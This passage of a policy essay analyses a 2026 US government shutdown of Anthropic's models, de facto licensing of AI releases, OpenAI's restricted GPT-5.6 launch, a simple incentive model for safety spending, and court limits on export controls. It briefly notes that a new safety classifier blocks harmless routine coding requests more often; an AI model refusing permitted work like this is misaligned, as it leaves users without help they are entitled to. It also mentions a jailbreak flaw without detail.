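The loss of Mythos 5 was worse for security because its users were looking for software flaws to fix. More than 100 American companies and agencies got it back on June 26, but foreign partners waited longer. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, which is a continuing problem. Foreign customers now know that Washington can cut them off from an American model without warning, which gives them a reason to buy from someone else.

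However, the shutdown may have made other developers more careful. A few weeks later, OpenAI's Sam Altman told CNBC that companies "really want to be confident" in their safety claims, Axios reported.

### Voluntary, or a license in practice?

On June 26, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. Altman called it "bad news" in a social media post. By July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

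The Center, a liberal think tank, argues that the June order, the export controls and the handling of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing, and that the system is voluntary "in name only". The administration says that taking part is voluntary and that it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Altman later described the experience as "a very productive process", but said there were things to improve.

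No law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but the company had just watched the government take down a rival's best model. Altman's praise doesn't show that OpenAI was free to refuse, since he would need the same officials' goodwill for the next release. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer that turned down a request and suffered no consequences, but when Anthropic resisted withdrawing Fable, the government imposed export controls.

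The Center is therefore right that officials can decide when a leading model reaches the public. But calling this licensing is too generous in one respect, because a license has criteria, a deadline and usually an appeal. A drug company, for example, knows what it must prove to the FDA. In early August, the administration finalized the framework that the June order required but didn't publish it, so the public can't tell what a developer must show or how long it must wait.

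This secrecy would make abuse hard to detect. The Center gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets only one political party use a powerful new model before an election. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened. It also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June controls may have been legitimate.

### Could this kind of pressure make developers safer?

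Punishment encourages safety only if careful developers are less likely to suffer it than careless ones. Suppose the government punishes a careless developer with probability q and a careful one with probability e, and the punishment costs P. A developer that cares only about money will spend up to

(q − e)P

on being careful. If a shutdown costs $500 million, and the chances are 50% for a careless developer and 10% for a careful one, good safeguards are worth up to $200 million. If the careful developer's chance rises to 40%, they are worth only $50 million. The developer might do better to spend its money on staying friendly with officials.

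A published standard would reduce e, because developers could tell in advance what would get them into trouble. In June there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak had to be to do that. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on Fable's safeguards against hacking in the month before launch, but it still lost the model over a flaw it considered minor.

The sanctions were also badly graduated. Officials skipped the middle of the enforcement pyramid, going from phone calls to a worldwide shutdown within a day. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition, but Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. This is partly because officials acting without an AI statute have few small penalties to choose from. No federal law lets them fine a developer for a weak safeguard. Officials responded more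 gradually in late June, when they restored Mythos to American organizations first, restored Fable a few days later, and asked OpenAI for a limited release instead of banning its model.

It's harder to judge whether the government treated developers equally. Weaker models that could reportedly do the same things as Fable stayed on the market. But OpenAI also had to delay a release, and a government that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably not have settled after 18 days. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI doesn't prove favoritism, because the two companies may not have asked for the same limits. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Still, after the events of February, nobody could be sure that the June controls were only about safety, and that doubt makes the controls less useful as a warning to others.

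The courts gave Anthropic partial protection from the Pentagon. Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after the company sued, but the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation and took more than six months to rule on it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for contractors that use Claude.

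Export controls are even harder to challenge. The 2018 law that authorizes them exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. Even if Anthropic had sued and won an injunction as quickly as it did in March, Fable would have returned only about a day sooner, so Anthropic had much more to gain by negotiating. As a result, no judge has ruled on whether the government can use export controls to take an AI model away from the public, so the next developer to receive such a letter will know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.
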